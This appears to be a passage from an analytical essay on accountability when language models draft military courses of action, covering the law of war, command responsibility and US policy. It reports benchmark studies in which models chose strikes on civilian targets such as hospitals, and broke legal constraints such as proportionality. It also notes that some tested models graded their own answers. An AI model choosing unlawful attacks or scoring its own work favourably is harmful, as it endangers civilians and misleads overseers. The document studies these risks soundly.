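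Accountability doesn't strictly require the staff to write the plan. Writing it is just a fairly reliable way to understand the problem and develop a second option. Canter separates the analysis of a problem from the deliverable that follows, such as a course of action or a decision brief. A staff could do the analysis itself, leave the writing to a model and still account for the plan. The brigade at Fort Polk came close to this when its officers worked out the plan and software wrote up the order.

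### What the law requires of planners

The law of war places duties on planners as well as commanders. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military, and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also call off an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

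People can comply with Article 57 without writing the plan themselves, but they can't just assume that a model has checked the targets. Early in the war with Iran, according to NOTUS, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. A staff that drafted its own plan from the same records could easily have made the same mistake, so somebody needed to check the building against a newer source regardless of who wrote the plan.

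Courts judge decisions to attack by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. When the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, in 2003, it asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Suppose a model's draft calls for shelling a warehouse with artillery, and an officer in the plans cell heard that afternoon that families were sheltering there. Even if the model didn't have this information, the headquarters did, and a court could well ask why nobody used it. But if a model has a good record of spotting protected sites, a reasonable commander might rely on it for that.

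Command responsibility is a separate and narrower rule. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, commanders can be guilty of crimes by forces under their effective control. This applies if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The rule applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, which a model can't do. A commander who approves a model's unlawful plan would instead answer for giving the order.

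Carelessness may not be enough for a conviction. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, so a commander who trusted a bad draft could breach Article 57 without committing this crime. Armed forces can still discipline people for negligence. In 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 personnel but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators concluded that those involved hadn't known they were attacking a hospital.

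### Do models choose lawful targets?

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested which targets models chose in 90 simulated crises. In each, six copies of the same model played rival nations for 14 turns, choosing three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included strikes on military targets, civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each played ten simulations set in the South China Sea, ten in eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

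All three models sometimes attacked civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 did so in 67 percent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in 17 percent. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, or about 1.4 percent of the 252 actions available to the six nations, while Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. These attacks did not vary significantly by region. The models chose dual-use targets much more often, about 15 to 17 times per simulation. Such strikes can be lawful but require planners to weigh the civilian harm carefully.

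Drinkall also used past attacks to estimate the civilian casualties from each strike on a dual-use or civilian target, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 late in them. A staff that uses one long session with a model throughout a campaign might want to check for the same drift. But these models are now old, and they were playing national leaders who could pick a refugee camp from a menu of targets, which isn't how a staff would use them.

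*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that is closer to staff work. Nine models recommended courses of action in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Three experts in military law wrote checklists for grading the answers. The table shows how often five of the models refused to answer, how often they mentioned the legal constraints in a scenario and how often they complied with them.

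| Model | Refused | Mentioned the constraint | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 25.4% | 31.0% |

Even 92 percent compliance leaves a lot to check. If plans involve five legal constraints each, and the model complies with each constraint 92 percent of the time, independently, about one plan in three will break the law. The most common violation was disproportionate force, followed by attacks on protected sites.

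Models that mentioned more constraints also complied with more of them. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happen because the model fails to recognise that a constraint applies. If so, a legal adviser may be able to prevent many of them by listing the protected sites before the model drafts the plan. Refusals were a poor indicator of compliance. The three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused scenarios set in the former Soviet region, so a staff's tool might work in one theatre but not in another.

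A headquarters that loses its link to a large model might turn to a small one that runs on a laptop, such as Llama-3.2-3B. That model's compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 percent when researchers compressed it heavily to save memory. The staff would probably do better to plan by hand.

Three of the tested models, including the two with the highest scores, also graded the answers, which may have inflated their scores. Neither study gave the same scenarios to officers, so we can't tell whether models break the law more often than staffs do. People make such mistakes too. The sleepless artillery teams described earlier fired on a simulated hospital that they would have refused to attack when rested.

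### Reasons nobody held

A staff that has worked out two positions for its reserve can tell the commander what it gave up by choosing the southern one. A model's draft also comes with reasons, often well written, but if the planners only read them, nobody on the staff has weighed them. This matters during the battle as well as at an inquiry. Suppose the draft puts the reserve in the south because of a single report of enemy tanks, and the report turns out to be false. A planner who chose the south because of that report will know to reconsider, but one who only repeated the reason at the briefing may not remember it.

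A convincing explanation doesn't prove that anyone weighed the reasons. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. Sometimes the experimenters secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. Most people didn't notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. A planner might likewise sincerely defend a model's draft without having weighed the reasons for it.

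But this also weakens the case for authorship, because it suggests that people's accounts of their own choices aren't fully reliable either. A note made at the time is better evidence. Before the briefing, the midnight cell could have written down why it preferred the south and what would make it switch to the north. That would take minutes rather than the hours needed to write a complete northern plan. Writing the full plan would make the planners think harder, though, and if they can no longer check a draft, their note may only paraphrase the model.

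### Turning down a safer plan

Suppose the staff's plan and the model's are equally likely to hold the far bank. Good evidence suggests that the staff's plan would kill ten civilians and the model's four. Under Article 57, a commander who picks the staff's plan needs a better reason than that the staff wrote it. When attackers can choose between several targets that offer a similar military advantage, Article 57 also requires them to choose the one that endangers civilians least. (The US government has said that it doesn't regard this last rule as customary law.)

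Soldiers' families could make a similar complaint. If 20 soldiers died under the staff's plan and only 12 would have died under the model's, the families would want to know why the general rejected the model's plan. "Nobody could explain it" would be a weak answer if trials had shown that such plans reliably saved lives. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials show that the drugs are effective.

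Planning tools have no comparable trials yet. DASH-3 scored plans on viability, and the losses in the COA-GPT study were units in a video game. A model's own casualty estimate is weaker evidence, because a mistake that makes its plan dangerous may also make the estimate too low. So when a general rejects a model's plan today, it is rarely one that anybody knows to be safer.

A plan can also be safer for some people and more dangerous for others. Suppose the model's plan would kill 12 soldiers and 10 civilians, and the staff's plan would kill 20 soldiers and 3 civilians. The totals are almost the same, and no accuracy score can show which plan is better. A recommendation for either plan in effect trades soldiers' lives against civilians'. If nobody notices, the headquarters will adopt that trade-off without anyone having decided on it. The commander should see both sets of estimates.

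The law doesn't clearly require a staff to use a model. Lawyers widely accept that armed forces needn't own precision weapons, but may have to use the ones they have when doing so is feasible and would spare civilians. If planning tools built up a good enough record, a headquarters that ignored one might likewise have to justify that choice. A rule that staffs draft their own plan first is compatible with this, as long as they then consider the model's draft fairly. The rule would be hard to defend if writing that plan took time that planners needed to verify targets.

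### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's use, the people blamed protect the system's reputation. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on how the automation had left them poorly prepared to take over.

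The major in the midnight example could end up in the same position. The major gave the model its inputs and the cell corrected its draft, so they look responsible on paper. But other people built the tool, bought it and set the deadline. If a software fault caused the wrong fuel estimate, punishing the major would leave the same fault in place at every other headquarters.

A staff-first rule could make this worse. If orders require an independent draft but leave no time for one, tired planners will write a token draft, and an inquiry may later treat it as proof that they considered the alternatives. Planners need either enough time to follow the rule or permission to tell the commander that nobody has checked the plan. Keeping a record of the model's version, inputs and output, and of the staff's changes, would also help an inquiry distinguish a software fault from a planning mistake.

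Planners can be at fault even when their tool is poor. If nobody told the general that the intelligence planner doubted the southern bridge, the midnight cell failed in its duty to advise, however persuasive the draft was.

### Rules written for weapons

The main US policy on military autonomy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), doesn't cover planning aids. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but excludes systems that are not weapons. It also includes the department's 2020 ethical principles for military AI in general, under which personnel remain responsible for how they use AI. Those principles don't specify who should draft a plan.

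*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the directive's phrase about human judgment requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It doesn't require a person to control every action by hand. A course of action settles much of the how, when, where and why in advance. A force could therefore follow the directive for every weapon it fires while largely accepting a model's choice of where and when to fire.

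The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon in June to update the directive within 90 days. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published an update by early December. The memorandum also holds commanders accountable for AI use, but that clause concerns censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, not the quality of plans.

*Defining Autonomy*, by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that the update should also cover software that selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A model whose draft goes to a staff and a commander would probably still fall outside that definition.

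Congress has come closer to regulating plans. NOTUS reports that the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment, but doesn't explain what that would involve. Liang (2026) adds in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. According to BillTrack50 (2026), the Senate withdrew a motion to take up its bill on July 23.

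The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, meaning those in operational use with at least 500 users a year. GenAI.mil has far more users than that. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that the assessments aren't due until January 2028 and the act sets no minimum standard of performance.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. It covers decision-support tools, including planning aids, as well as weapons. It calls on states to train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. But it isn't legally binding, and it leaves open whether the staff or the model should draft first.

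No court or public inquiry appears to have decided who is responsible for a military plan that a model drafted, but civilian courts have dealt with a simpler version of the problem. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge held the lawyers to their duty to make sure their filings were accurate, but didn't object to the use of an AI tool. A military court could treat a wrong fuel figure in the midnight plan the same way, since the planners could have checked it. This reasoning would be harder to apply to the decision to put the reserve in the south, because the planners had nowhere to look up the right answer.
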